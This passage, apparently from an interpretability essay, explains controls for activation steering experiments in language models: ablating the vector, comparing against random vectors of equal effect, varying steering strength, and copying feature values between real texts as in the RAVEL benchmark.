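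A vector can also produce X because a small part of it points towards X. If v has length 1 and mostly represents formality, but has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the sentiment direction, adding 20v moves the activation by 2 along that direction. This could be more than activations ever vary along it in ordinary text.

The most direct control is to remove v from texts where it is naturally active, as Hoang and colleagues do. In the bridge example, removing v would have no effect on bridges. If removing v reduces X, the model was using v for X in those texts. If X doesn't decrease, that is weaker evidence that the model wasn't using v, because several features can represent the same concept, and the others may be enough without v.

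Another control is to steer with other vectors that disturb the model equally. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare each feature with two random ones, and set the strengths so that all three change the next-token probabilities by the same amount. This control matters because, when Basu and colleagues tested Steerling, random concepts corrected at least as many missed hazards as hazard-related ones did.

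Experimenters should also vary the steering strength. An effect that appears while v is within its normal range is better evidence than one that appears only far above it, as in the bridge example. Very strong steering can also make the text incoherent. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues doubled their strongest setting, a feature for buying things made the model repeat "purchase" over and over.

Taking a feature's new value from another real text avoids setting the feature to an unnatural strength. The RAVEL benchmark, as Hoang and colleagues describe it, does this with cities. The experimenter copies the relevant part of the representation from a sentence about Tokyo into one about Paris, then checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan. The test also measures side effects, because the model should still give the right language and continent for Paris.
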